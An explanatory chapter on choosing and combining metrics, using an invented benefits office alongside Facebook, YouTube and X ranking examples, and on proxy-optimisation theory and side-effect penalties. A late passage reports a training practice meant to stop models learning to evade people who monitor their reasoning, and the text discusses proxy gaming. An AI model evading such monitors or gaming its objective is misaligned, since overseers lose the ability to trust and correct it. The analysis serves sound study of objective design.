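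*Measuring the right thing* proposes a way to justify the choice of a metric. The assessor asks what purpose the concept of fairness serves in this setting, picks the conception of fairness that best serves that purpose, and then picks the metric that fits that conception. The paper's main example is a bank deciding on loans. In simulations, the seemingly fair policy of approving two groups at the same rate sometimes harmed the disadvantaged group, because the bank gave its members loans they could not repay. Under the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the worst-off, the bank should instead focus on the mistake that harms applicants most, which is a loan that ends in default. In medical diagnosis, the most harmful mistake may be a missed illness.

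By the same reasoning, the benefits office could choose as its metric the share of honest applicants it checks, because a held payment probably does them the most harm. A councillor who thinks that equal treatment means equal evidence for each check could still object. The procedure makes that disagreement visible but does not resolve it. *Measuring the right thing* acknowledges that the loan example adopts Rawls's account because of its influence, without showing that it suits lending. Giving an explicit reason is still useful, because it makes it harder for an office to publish whichever metric makes it look best.

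### Accurate records that do not support the claim

Organisations often already have numbers they collected for another purpose. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses the reports that companies testing self-driving cars had to file in California. The reports recorded how far the cars had driven and how often the automated system disengaged, for example because a human took over. A company with fewer disengagements per mile may have safer software, or it may have chosen easier roads. Federal crash reports have a different gap, since they omit the number of miles driven. Both sets of reports can be accurate without showing which company's cars are safer.

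The benefits office could make the same mistake with complaints. Suppose the law requires every office to report complaints about held payments, and in one month this office reports 12 and a neighbouring one reports 20. If this office carried out 100 checks that month and the neighbour carried out 400, the complaint rates are 12% and 5%. These rates are still hard to compare if one office takes complaints by telephone and the other requires a letter.

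Lin and colleagues recommend starting with the claim and then writing down what evidence would support it. This includes what the events stand for, how many opportunities there were for them to occur, which conditions the claim covers, how staff recorded the events and who controlled the data. Control of the data is a difficult issue because the operator usually has the best data but is the least independent. Waymo, for example, could compare its crashes over 7.14 million miles with those of human drivers because it knew its own mileage. Lin and colleagues do not test their proposal, and they leave open how well it would work outside driving.

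They also advise developers to plan how to collect this evidence before launch, since it may be impossible to recover later. The benefits office has never recorded how long it holds payments after the documents arrive, so it may never have a baseline for that delay.

### Several metrics and people's own accounts

Thomas and Uminsky object to relying on metrics for reasons beyond the problem of proxies. They argue that people will game metrics, that metrics favour the short term, and that technology companies collect many of theirs, such as clicks, in environments designed to be addictive. In one of their examples, Wells Fargo treated the number of products it sold to each customer as a sign of a lasting relationship. Employees under heavy pressure to sell more opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. The examples show that metrics can fail badly, but Thomas and Uminsky do not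 try to estimate how often this happens.

They recommend that organisations keep using metrics, but use several at once, combine them with qualitative accounts, and involve the people most affected. Several metrics are harder to game than one. The law firm Clifford Chance, for instance, stopped basing bonuses on billable hours and used seven criteria instead, including the quality of work and mentoring. Qualitative accounts can reveal things that nobody thought to count, such as the cleaner's rent, which the office would have learned about if it had interviewed her.

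This advice leaves several problems unsolved. Metrics from the same database can share the same error, so four of them may look like independent evidence when they are not. A handful of interviews can show that a harm exists, but not how common it is. Thomas and Uminsky also advise against combining the metrics into a single score. Separate metrics work for a report to the council, but the office still has to choose 100 applications, and a model that ranks them needs a single objective that weights each metric. The advice also doesn't cover what the office should do if delays fall while more eligible people withdraw.

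### Metrics for the benefits office

The office can now fill in part of its metric table. To measure correct payments, it reviews 50 randomly chosen decisions a month, including both checked and unchecked ones. If 5% of decisions are wrong, the monthly result will typically be off by about 3 percentage points by chance, so a rise from 5% to 8% in one month is weak evidence that errors have increased. Over a year of 600 reviews, the typical error falls to about 0.9 points.

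| Consideration | Metric | Known error | Delay before the figure is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct payments | Share of randomly reviewed decisions with the right amount | About 3 points of random error a month; reviewers miss some errors | 6 weeks |
| Money recovered | Euros repaid each month after checks | Includes money the office later returns on appeal | 1 month |
| Delay for honest applicants | Average days by which the first payment is late after a check that finds no error | 4 days too low for paper forms; omits people who give up | 3 months |
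| Unequal rates of checking | Share of honest applicants checked in each group | The office must estimate how many unchecked applicants are honest | 12 months |
| Eligible people who withdraw | Share of eligible people in a telephone sample of those who withdrew | Omits people who don't answer | 3 months |
| Caseworkers' time | Hours logged per check | Omits phone calls and later corrections | 1 month |
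| Debts from errors found late | Euros owed because of errors more than six months old | Omits errors that nobody finds | At least 12 months |
| Privacy of bank records | Number of honest applicants who had to show bank statements | Treats every request as equally intrusive | 1 month |
| Costs to landlords and charities | Hours that local charities spend on held payments | Charities estimate from memory; omits landlords | 3 months |
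| Entitled people who never apply | None yet | Unknown | Unknown |
| Payments held after documents arrive | Days from the last document to payment | Staff log some documents late | 1 month, once recording starts |

The last column supports Thomas and Uminsky's point about the short term. The figure for money recovered is available within a month, but debts from missed errors take a year or more to appear. If the council reviews the system after its first two months, it will see the savings but won't yet have figures on delays or withdrawals.

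## Combining metrics into an objective

The benefits office needs a rule for choosing between applications, or between versions of its system, when one metric improves and another gets worse.

### Weighted sums, constraints and strict priorities

Suppose the office tries three ways of running its 100 monthly checks. (All the office's figures are still invented.)

| Version | What caseworkers ask for | Errors found | Total days that honest applicants wait |
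|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three months of bank statements | 30 | 2,700 |
| B | One month of bank statements | 24 | 1,700 |
| C | A phone call | 20 | 900 |

The most common objective is a weighted sum, such as errors found minus *w* × days of waiting. The weight sets how many days of waiting one found error makes up for. If *w* is 0.01, that number is 100, and C scores highest with 11, against 7 for B and 3 for A. If *w* is 0.004, the number is 250, and A scores highest.

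The exchange rate is the same no matter who waits, so one applicant who waits 100 days counts the same as 100 applicants who wait a day each. The size of a weight is also a poor measure of importance, because it depends on the units. A weight of 0.01 per day is the same as 0.07 per week.

The office would not choose version B under any weight. Moving from C to B finds four more errors and adds 800 days, so B beats C only if an error is worth more than 200 days. Moving from B to A finds six more errors and adds 1,000 days, so A beats B whenever an error is worth more than about 167 days. Any weight that favours B over C therefore also favours A over B. B is still an efficient trade-off, since neither of the other versions beats it on both metrics.

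A set of results is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. When the set is convex, each efficient result scores best under some weighted sum. Three separate versions are not a convex set, and B is slightly worse than some point on the line between A and C, so no weighted sum selects it.

The office could fill in that line by using A in four months out of nine and C in the other five. It would then average 24.4 errors and 1,700 days, slightly better than B. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) proves that the achievable combinations of correct flags and correct passes form a convex set if models may decide some cases at random. The office may not want to mix A and C this way, because an honest applicant checked in an A month would wait about 27 days longer than one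 checked in a C month, for no reason connected with her form.

A constraint can select B directly. If the council allows at most 1,800 days of waiting a month and wants as many errors found as possible, B is the best version left. Guardrail metrics work this way. But a constraint also has odd exchange rates, because extra waiting doesn't matter until it reaches the limit, and then no number of errors found can make up for exceeding it. A version that found 60 errors with 1,801 days of waiting would lose to B. The council should also know how the limit affects the number of errors found before it votes. Lowering it from 1,800 to 1,600 days, for example, would mean switching to C and finding four fewer errors.

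Under strict priority, the office ranks the metrics and uses the second only to break ties on the first. If errors rank first, A wins, and it would still win if its applicants waited 10,000 days. Exact ties are rare, so the second metric hardly ever affects the choice.

The office could treat versions within two errors of each other as tied and prefer the one with less waiting, but then its preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three other versions find 30, 28 and 26 errors, with 2,700, 2,600 and 2,500 days of waiting. The second beats the first and the third beats the second on waiting, but the first beats the third on errors. The office can avoid this by keeping every version within two errors of the one that finds the most, then choosing the shortest wait among those.

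### The weight inside a threshold

An office that has never discussed weights still uses one if it has a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that an application contains an error, c_FP the cost of a needless check (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of a missed error (a false negative). Leaving the application alone has an expected cost of *p* × c_FN. Checking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × c_FP. The office should check when the first amount is larger, which happens when

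*p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If the loss is 1 for a needless check and 4 for a missed error, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. Hiranandani and colleagues state the same rule in terms of rewards for correct decisions.

The formula can also be used in reverse: a threshold *t* implies that a missed error is (1 − *t*) / *t* times as bad as a needless check. The benefits office's threshold this month is 0.15, so it acts as if a missed error were 5.7 times as bad. If it had enough staff for only 50 checks, the threshold might rise to 0.30, and the implied ratio would fall to 2.3 even if nobody had changed their mind about how bad missed errors are.

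The ratio reflects the office's values only if the office could choose the threshold freely. If it would check more applications given more staff, it thinks missed errors are more than 5.7 times as bad as needless checks. If it believes the ratio is 4, it should leave some of its 100 checks unused, because applications that score between 0.15 and 0.2 aren't worth checking. It would still check the cleaner, whose score is 0.31, unless it thought a missed error was less than 2.2 times as bad as a needless check.

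This arithmetic also requires the scores to be real probabilities. If Amsterdam's were, its threshold of 0.56 would imply that missing a case was slightly less bad than a needless investigation. But cases worth investigating were overrepresented in the training data. If their true share was the 7% that staff normally flagged, and the training cases differed from ordinary ones only in that proportion, a score of 0.56 meant a probability of about 9%. The threshold would then imply that a missed case was at least ten times as bad as a needless investigation, so a council that approved it could have weighted the two errors the opposite way from what it intended.

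### Where weights come from

Often a manager chooses the weights. This is quick and makes one person responsible for them, but that person may never have met anyone who waited five weeks for money.

Another way is to ask the people affected. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) describes WeBuildAI, a project with a non-profit that delivers donated food. Researchers helped the groups involved, including volunteer drivers and local charities, build models of their preferred trade-offs, for example between a driver's travel time and the poverty of a neighbourhood. For each donation, every model ranks the possible matches, and a voting rule picks one. The groups don't have to agree on one set of weights, but someone still has to decide which groups get a vote.

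Hiranandani and colleagues point out that people are often inaccurate when they give absolute values, so instead of asking a practitioner for weights, they ask only which of two systems she prefers. They call this metric elicitation. Suppose a councillor has to choose between a system that finds 30 errors and checks 70 honest applicants, and one that finds 23 errors and checks 37. If she picks the second, she thinks finding seven more errors is not worth 33 more needless checks, so for her, finding an error is worth less than about 4.7 needless checks. Each answer narrows the range of weights she could have in mind.

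The procedure gives correct flags a weight of cos θ and correct passes a weight of sin θ. At θ = 0° only finding errors counts, and at 90° only leaving honest applicants alone counts. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) sets out the search:

1. Start with the whole range from 0° to 90°.
2. Divide the range into four equal parts, which gives five angles.
3. For each angle, work out the best possible system. It flags an application when *p* is at least sin θ / (sin θ + cos θ).
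4. Ask the practitioner to compare each system with its neighbour, which takes four questions.
5. Find the system she prefers to its neighbours. Keep the lower half of the range if it is the first or second system, the middle half if it is the third, and the upper half if it is the fourth or fifth.
6. Repeat until the range is narrower than a chosen tolerance, and return the midpoint of the last range divided.

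The search works because the practitioner's satisfaction rises to a single peak along the range and then falls. With limited data, her answers may suggest that a system is worse than both its neighbours. The search then treats satisfaction as still rising there.

A councillor who thinks a missed error is four times as bad as a needless check has a true angle of about 14°, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.2. In the first round she compares systems with thresholds of 0, 0.29, 0.5, 0.71 and 1. She prefers 0.29 to its neighbours, so the search keeps the thresholds from 0 to 0.5 (0° to 45°). In the second round she compares thresholds of 0, 0.17, 0.29, 0.40 and 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.02 radians, or about 1°, the search ends after seven rounds and 28 questions. If she answers consistently, the result is within 0.01 of her true threshold.

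Practitioners make mistakes when comparing systems, especially when two are almost equally good. Hiranandani and colleagues allow the practitioner to answer wrongly whenever the difference in value is smaller than ε_Ω. Each weight is then off by at most √2 ε + (2/k₀)√(2k₁ε_Ω), where ε is the tolerance and k₀ and k₁ describe how many cases have probabilities near the best threshold. Because of the square root, even a small ε_Ω can allow a fairly large error, and reducing ε_Ω to a quarter only halves the second term.

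In their test on artificial data, a program with known weights answered the questions, and the search recovered those weights to within about 0.01. This shows that the search works for a respondent who has fixed weights and applies them, but not that a councillor has such weights or would give the same answers a month later. This version of the method also covers only correct and incorrect flags, so the councillor can't use it to say how much a longer wait matters.

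*Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* suggests that a population of users could take the practitioner's place. A company would show two systems to different groups of users and treat the one with higher engagement as preferred. The search would then recover the weights that predict engagement, which may differ from the weights users would choose if asked.

### Facebook, YouTube and X

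Social media companies have faced this problem at a much larger scale. Stray uses public posts, interviews, financial reports and research articles to reconstruct what Facebook and YouTube did. He worked for the Partnership on AI, which receives donations from Facebook and Google, though neither company funded the article.

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal of Facebook's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions". Facebook researchers had cited studies suggesting that people feel better when they interact with friends on social media and worse when they only scroll. The company already surveyed a panel of thousands of people about the most meaningful content they had seen. It could not ask everyone about every post, so it built a model to predict, from past behaviour and the content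 of a post, whether a user would have a meaningful interaction. It then added this prediction to the objective used to rank posts in the News Feed.

In simplified form, a feed of this kind gives each post the score

w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + … + w_m × P(meaningful interaction)

where each P is a predicted probability. Well-being itself appears nowhere in the formula. Facebook used survey answers as a proxy for well-being and the model's predictions as a proxy for survey answers. The effects on well-being happen outside Facebook, where the system cannot observe them. If the research on scrolling was wrong, or true only of some users, the feed could get better at producing meaningful interactions without making anyone happier.

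Facebook told investors that related changes to its video product had cut the time people spent on the site by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. Stray takes this as a sign that the new term had substantial weight. But the figure is for video and includes the effects of other quality changes, so it is weak evidence about the News Feed. Facebook published no evaluation of the effect on well-being. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* adds that users answered the surveys but had no say in choosing the metric.

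The Washington Post reported in 2021, based on internal documents, that starting in 2017 Facebook had given each emoji reaction, including the angry one, five times the weight of a like. Facebook's researchers found that posts with many angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation, and in 2020 the company cut the angry reaction's weight to zero.

YouTube began with a single metric. In 2011, the engineer Cristos Goodrow urged its leaders to optimise watch time instead of views, arguing that people who watch for longer are happier. The company later concluded that long viewing did not always mean a positive experience, and in 2015 it began adding survey-based measures of satisfaction. A 2019 technical paper by YouTube staff describes an objective with two groups of terms, for engagement and satisfaction. The passage Stray quotes gives likes and ratings as examples of satisfaction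 but does not give any weights.

YouTube also used something closer to a constraint when it stopped recommending tabloid-style videos. Watch time fell by half a percent in the first three weeks, but within three months it recovered and rose further, which Goodrow attributes to people looking for more satisfying videos. A three-week test would have shown only the loss. The trade-off between two metrics can therefore change as people adapt, so an office that sets its weights from a one-month trial may set them wrong.

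X, formerly Twitter, has published parts of its ranking code. In 2023, X gave a predicted like a weight of 0.5 and a predicted reply a weight of 13.5, so one reply counted as much as 27 likes. According to X, it originally set the weights so that each kind of action contributed about equally to the average score, so a large weight could partly reflect how rare an action was. The code X released in January 2026 also adds up weighted predictions of what a user will do, but omits the weights' values. Readers can see which actions count for or against a post, but they would have to estimate the relative weights from what the feed promotes.

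### Teams optimise too

Goodrow recalls that YouTube's engineers looked for changes that would raise watch time by as little as 0.2%, and found around 150 in 2016. If each change had added exactly 0.2% and the effects had compounded, watch time would have risen by about 35%.

A company can optimise for watch time even if it trains no model on it. Engineers propose a change, test it, and keep it if watch time rises. Training a model works much the same way, except that software proposes the changes and makes far more of them. Stray therefore treats a company's managers, engineers and algorithms as one optimising system.

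The benefits office's model is trained only to match past labels. But suppose the head of the office judges the data team on how much money is recovered each month. The team tries new inputs, a different queue order and a sterner letter to applicants, and keeps whatever brings in more money. After a year the system will favour applications with large recoverable sums, but an auditor who read only the training code would miss this because nobody has added money to the model's objective.

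Small side effects can accumulate unnoticed. Suppose each change the team keeps adds half a day to honest applicants' waits. If the waits of the 70 honest applicants have a standard deviation of 15 days, the monthly average varies by about 1.8 days by chance, so no single monthly test would reveal the increase. After ten such changes, the average wait is five days longer. The office would be more likely to notice if it compared the current system with last year's version as well as last month's.

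The team can also report improvements that are due to chance. If it tests 20 useless changes and keeps any whose measured gain would occur by chance only one time in 20, it will keep one on average.

### Held-out metrics

Optimising a metric makes it less reliable evidence of success. The office will tend to pick versions whose results were lucky, and caseworkers who know that the office counts errors may start recording trivial ones. A held-out metric avoids some of this because the office keeps it out of the objective and uses it as an independent check.

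For example, the office can hold out its monthly review of 50 randomly chosen decisions. Suppose the errors found by checks rise from 30 to 38 a month, while the share of correct decisions in the random reviews stays the same over a year. The extra errors found may be too small to matter, or the new checks may be causing as many wrong decisions as they correct.

Engineers usually test a model on past cases held out of training, which shows whether the patterns it learned apply to new cases. But they test it against the same label it was trained on, so if caseworkers have always mistaken tax refunds for income, the model will look accurate when it repeats their mistake. The random reviews could reveal the mistake if the reviewers know how to treat a tax refund.

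Engineers who see a held-out metric every week can still optimise it by hand, even if it is not in the code, by dropping any change that makes it worse. A guardrail metric has this weakness by design, because the team looks for changes that stay within the limit. The office could have the council's auditors collect the held-out figures and share them twice a year. It could also replace a held-out metric after some time, following Stray's advice to keep monitoring and changing the metrics in use.

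According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) apply a similar idea by hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that score the model in training, so that it does not learn to evade people who monitor that reasoning.

When a metric is held out of the objective, the system gets no direct pressure to improve it. If the office cares most about eligible people who withdraw, holding out withdrawals may keep that measurement reliable but leave applicants worse off. One solution is to measure the same consideration in two ways and include only one of the measures in the objective. For example, the office could include recorded delay and hold out applicants' own reports of when their money arrived.

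The office can now fill in the objective column of its metric table. It needs separate entries for the model and the staff. It can also add what it plans to do with each metric.

| Consideration | Is it in the model's objective? | Do staff have a target for it? | Planned use of the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct payments | Only as errors found in past checks | No | Held out |
| Money recovered | No | Yes | Staff target |
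| Delay for honest applicants | No | No | Guardrail of two extra days |
| Unequal rates of checking | No | No | Yearly report |
| Eligible people who withdraw | No | No | Held out |
| Caseworkers' time | No | Yes | Limit of 100 checks |
| Debts from errors found late | No | No | Yearly report |
| Privacy of bank records | No | No | Monthly report |
| Costs to landlords and charities | No | No | Quarterly report |
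| Entitled people who never apply | No | No | No metric yet |
| Payments held after documents arrive | No | No | Monthly report, once recording starts |

Eight of the eleven considerations are in neither the model's objective nor a staff target. The guardrail covers one of them, the delay for honest applicants, but only prevents it from increasing by more than two days.

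## What optimisation does to considerations the objective omits

As the benefits office gets better at finding errors and recovering money, the eight considerations outside its model's objective and its staff targets could improve, get worse or stay as they are. A mathematical model of incomplete objectives shows when they get worse, and how much that can cost. (The office's figures are still invented.)

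### A model of an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world with L numbers, called attributes, each standing for something people care about. True utility, U, is how good the world is overall, and it rises with every attribute. People can't write down all of U, so they give the system a proxy that contains only J of the L attributes.

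A resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, rules out any state s that would take too much money, time or attention. C rises with every attribute, because increasing any attribute uses resources. Each attribute also has a lower bound, the worst level it can reach. The system changes the world bit by bit until the proxy is as high as these limits allow.

Their Theorem 1 states that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. To see why, suppose an omitted attribute is still above its lower bound in the final state. The system could reduce that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy contains by a small amount. This would raise the proxy, since the proxy doesn't include the reduced attribute, so the system would not have settled on this state.

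The omitted attributes can fall even if nobody wants them to. In the benefits office, caseworkers divide their hours between examining bank statements and releasing payments once an applicant's documents have arrived. They have a target for money recovered but none for releasing payments. As long as caseworkers spend any time releasing payments, the office can recover a little more money by moving some of that time to examining bank statements.

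### A recommender with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four values. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the values can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality.

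In this example, no attribute can fall below zero. The model needs this limit because the square of a number rises with the number only above zero. The feed starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being. The squares already add up to 100, so the system can raise the first two attributes only by lowering the others. It raises the first two equally and lowers the last two equally.

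| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the trade is good, because each unit of revenue gained means losing only about a seventh of a unit of diversity. That loss rises to one unit at (5, 5, 5, 5) and seven units at (7, 7, 1, 1). The last 1% rise in the proxy, from 14 to 14.14, lowers true utility by 1.86. The proxy makes two-thirds of its total gain before utility starts to fall, so a trial that ended at that point would have shown both rising.

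The starting point matters as much as the proxy. A feed that starts at (2, 2, 2, 2) has a utility of only 8, because it leaves most of the available attention unused, so the same end point of 14.14 is a big improvement. A benefits office whose old procedure was chaotic might likewise gain from optimising a poor proxy.

Adding a metric to the proxy also helps. If the proxy is the sum of J of the four attributes, the system ends with a utility of 10√J. That is 10 for revenue alone, 14.14 for revenue and engagement, and 17.32 for revenue, engagement and diversity. The last is higher than the 16 the feed started with, even though well-being still falls to zero.

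### When the loss has no limit

In the recommender, omitted attributes cannot fall below zero, which limits the damage. Theorem 2 covers what happens if they can fall much further. Its one condition is that, for every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact, which here means that it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity. Loosely, any change to the world becomes either impossible or undesirable if taken far enough.

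Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if incomplete proxies can do unlimited harm. The harm is unlimited in the sense that, for any level of utility u, optimising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or less if an omitted attribute's lower bound is low enough. This applies to any omitted attribute and to any proxy that rises with each attribute it contains.

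*Against Proxy Optimization* (Sven Neth, 2026) gives an example of how optimising a proxy can sacrifice an attribute it omits. True utility is happiness *x* plus beauty *y*, but the proxy is *x* alone, and the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. If neither attribute can go below zero, the system ends at *x* = 4.25 and *y* = 0. If beauty can fall to −10, happiness rises only to 4.32, while utility drops to −5.68. If beauty can fall to −100, happiness is still about 4.32, and utility drops to about −96. The system keeps lowering beauty for almost no gain in happiness because the proxy leaves beauty out.

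One of Neth's two objections to Theorem 2 is that it doesn't show that any particular proxy does harm, because the result depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. In his example, with lower bounds of zero, a world that starts at (3, 3) falls from a utility of 6 to 4.25, while one that starts at (2, 2) rises from 4 to 4.25. In the benefits office, a law requiring payments to go out within ten days of the last document would act as a lower bound. Without it, payments could stay on hold for months.

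His other objection is that the condition rules out any utility function with a lower bound. Suppose utility can never be less than 0. For u = 0, the set contains every state that satisfies the resource constraint, including states with arbitrarily low attribute values, so it is unbounded and therefore not compact. But a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes two other conditions that allow for a floor:

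- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound. By Theorem 1, the proxy's end state has all of them at their lower bounds, so it can't be one of the best states.
- Actual Balance: at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound today, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its lower bound is worse than today. Optimising the proxy to the end is then worse than doing nothing.

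Actual Balance requires only a judgement about which states are worse than the present one, not weights. A councillor could accept it for the benefits office by agreeing that no amount of recovered money would make up for every eligible person giving up.

Neth also defines two measures of the damage. Ideal proxy loss is the highest feasible utility minus the utility at the proxy's end state. Actual proxy loss is the utility at the start minus the utility at the end state. For the recommender that starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), the ideal loss is 20 − 14.14 = 5.86 and the actual loss is 16 − 14.14 = 1.86. For the recommender that starts at (2, 2, 2, 2), the ideal loss is the same, but the actual loss is −6.14, which is a gain. The ideal loss is also the most utility worth giving up to measure and optimise true utility instead.

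The recommender also shows that a proxy can do harm when Actual Balance fails. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), a feed with no diversity but 5.77 of everything else would raise utility to 17.32, and so would a feed with no well-being but 5.77 of everything else. Neither omitted attribute therefore meets the condition, but the proxy still causes a loss because it drives both to zero together. Actual Balance guarantees a loss, but its failure doesn't show that the proxy is safe.

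### Goodhart's law and what the model leaves out

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This can happen in several ways. Picking extreme scores partly picks random error, as with the office's slowest teams, and people can game a target, as Wells Fargo's employees did. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a third way, in which the system takes resources from whatever the target omits, even without measurement error or dishonesty.

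The pattern also appears outside constructed examples. Neth cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which reinforcement learning against a simplified reward model produced a similar rise and fall. But neither theorem is evidence that a particular recommender or benefits system has passed its peak, and the theoretical model omits several things that would affect whether it has.

It doesn't directly cover correlated proxies, which are not part of what they stand for. The office doesn't value the number of errors found in itself, but that number tends to rise when payments become more accurate. Neth points out that Theorem 1 requires only that the proxy rise with the attributes it contains, so the theorem still applies if true utility depends on *x* alone and the proxy on *y* alone. If *x* and *y* compete for resources, the system lowers *x* to its minimum, however well they correlated before.

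The model also leaves out uncertainty. It treats true utility as a single known function, although real councillors disagree about it, and it attributes every change in the world to the system. Finally, both theorems describe where optimisation ends but not how long it takes. An office that makes two small changes a year may never reach the point where utility starts to fall, while a company that makes 150 changes a year, as YouTube did, may pass it quickly.

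A proxy can also fail without omitting any attribute. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that contain every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. They assume that the feasible states are bounded, so their result also covers cases that Theorem 2 excludes. A state is efficient if no feasible state is at least as good on every attribute and better on one. They prove that a proxy containing every attribute can reduce utility to a given level or lower exactly when some efficient state has a utility that low.

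In the recommender, the worst efficient state is (10, 0, 0, 0), with a utility of 10. The system can end up close to this state even when the proxy includes all four attributes. If revenue has ten times the weight of each of the others, the system ends at about (9.85, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99), with a utility of 12.81. This is worse than the 14.14 it gets by leaving out diversity and well-being and weighting the other two equally. Including every consideration in an objective therefore doesn't prevent poor results if the weights are badly wrong.

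Cross and colleagues also show that a proxy can be right almost everywhere and still fail. In one of their examples, a system controls two railway switches, which can be set in four combinations. Its objective gives three of the combinations exactly the value that people give them, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide, so the system chooses that one. These results show only that such proxies exist, and Cross and colleagues say they do not know how likely training is to produce one.

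### Three remedies and what they require

The most direct remedy is to hold the omitted attributes fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the system can't change them, and the proxy counts the remaining attributes the same way true utility does, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. But the recommender then cannot improve at all from (1, 1, 7, 7), where diversity and well-being already account for 98 of the 100 units. From (2, 2, 2, 2), it reaches a utility of 17.56, compared with 14.14 if it is free to reduce diversity and well-being.

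To hold an attribute fixed, somebody has to measure it often enough to notice a change. The office does this loosely for the delay to honest applicants, with its guardrail of two extra days. It can't do the same for eligible people who never apply, because it has no metric for them.

A second remedy is to keep revising the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

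(∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i)

The sensitivity of attribute *i* is roughly how much true utility rises if one more unit of resources goes to it. A proxy made of the J most sensitive attributes provably raises true utility as long as the world changes only a little before people choose the attributes again.

In the recommender, an attribute at level *s* has a sensitivity of 1/(2*s*). At the start, the sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the original proxy is the right one. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four have a sensitivity of 0.1. Beyond that point, diversity and well-being matter more, so the designers should stop optimising the original proxy.

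The proof assumes that the system lowers an omitted attribute only as far as the proxy's gain requires. Without this assumption, the system might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny increase in revenue, and only turning it off immediately would guarantee against a loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combine the two remedies. If people repeatedly give the system a proxy made of the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds the others fixed, the world converges to the best feasible state.

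Neth objects that this remedy assumes away the original problem. Any attribute might have to enter the proxy at some point, so people must be able to measure every attribute and know how true utility responds to each. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy.

He considers the more modest approach of optimising the best proxy available, stopping when things get worse, and looking for a better proxy. People then need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, but even this can be hard to find out in time. If the recommender's designers notice the fall at once, they stop near a utility of 20. If they learn of it only when the proxy is at 14, utility has already fallen back to 16. The benefits office would have to wait at least a year for figures on debts from missed errors.

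A fall can also have another cause, such as a rise in rents, or be temporary, like the dip in YouTube's watch time.

| Remedy | Recommender's utility, starting from 16 | What someone has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Hold omitted attributes fixed | 16 | Every omitted attribute |
| Revise the proxy by sensitivity | 20 | Every attribute, and how much true utility depends on each |
| Stop when things get worse | 20 at best, less if the news is late | Whether true utility is falling, and whether the system is the cause |

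### Penalties for side effects

Designers normally need a list of the omitted attributes to hold them fixed. Some researchers have tried to do without one by penalising a system for changing the world more than its task requires. Most of this work concerns reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect reward.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this total reward at each step:

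*r* − β × *d*(current state; baseline state)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *d* is how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, an agent crossing a room should walk around a vase, because breaking it saves only a few steps. An agent told to make an omelette should still break the eggs, because it can't earn the reward otherwise.

Their measure of *d* is called relative reachability. For each possible state of the world, they calculate how easily the agent could reach it from the baseline and from the current state. The reachability R is 1 if the agent is already there, falls with the number of steps needed, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

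*d* = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

A room has two vases, each either whole or broken, which gives four possible states. The agent can reach all four while both vases are whole. If we ignore the number of steps, breaking one vase gives a penalty of 2/4 = 0.5, because it puts two states permanently out of reach. Breaking both puts three out of reach, and the penalty is 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, gives a penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other.

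Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure change by what the agent could still achieve. They give it several auxiliary goals besides its task. Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect for goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

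Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and that after doing nothing the agent could collect 10 for one and 6 for the other. After a certain action it could collect 7 and 8. The changes add up to 3 + 2 = 5, and the scale is 16. With λ = 0.67, the penalty for the action subtracts 0.67 × 5/16 ≈ 0.21 from the agent's reward.

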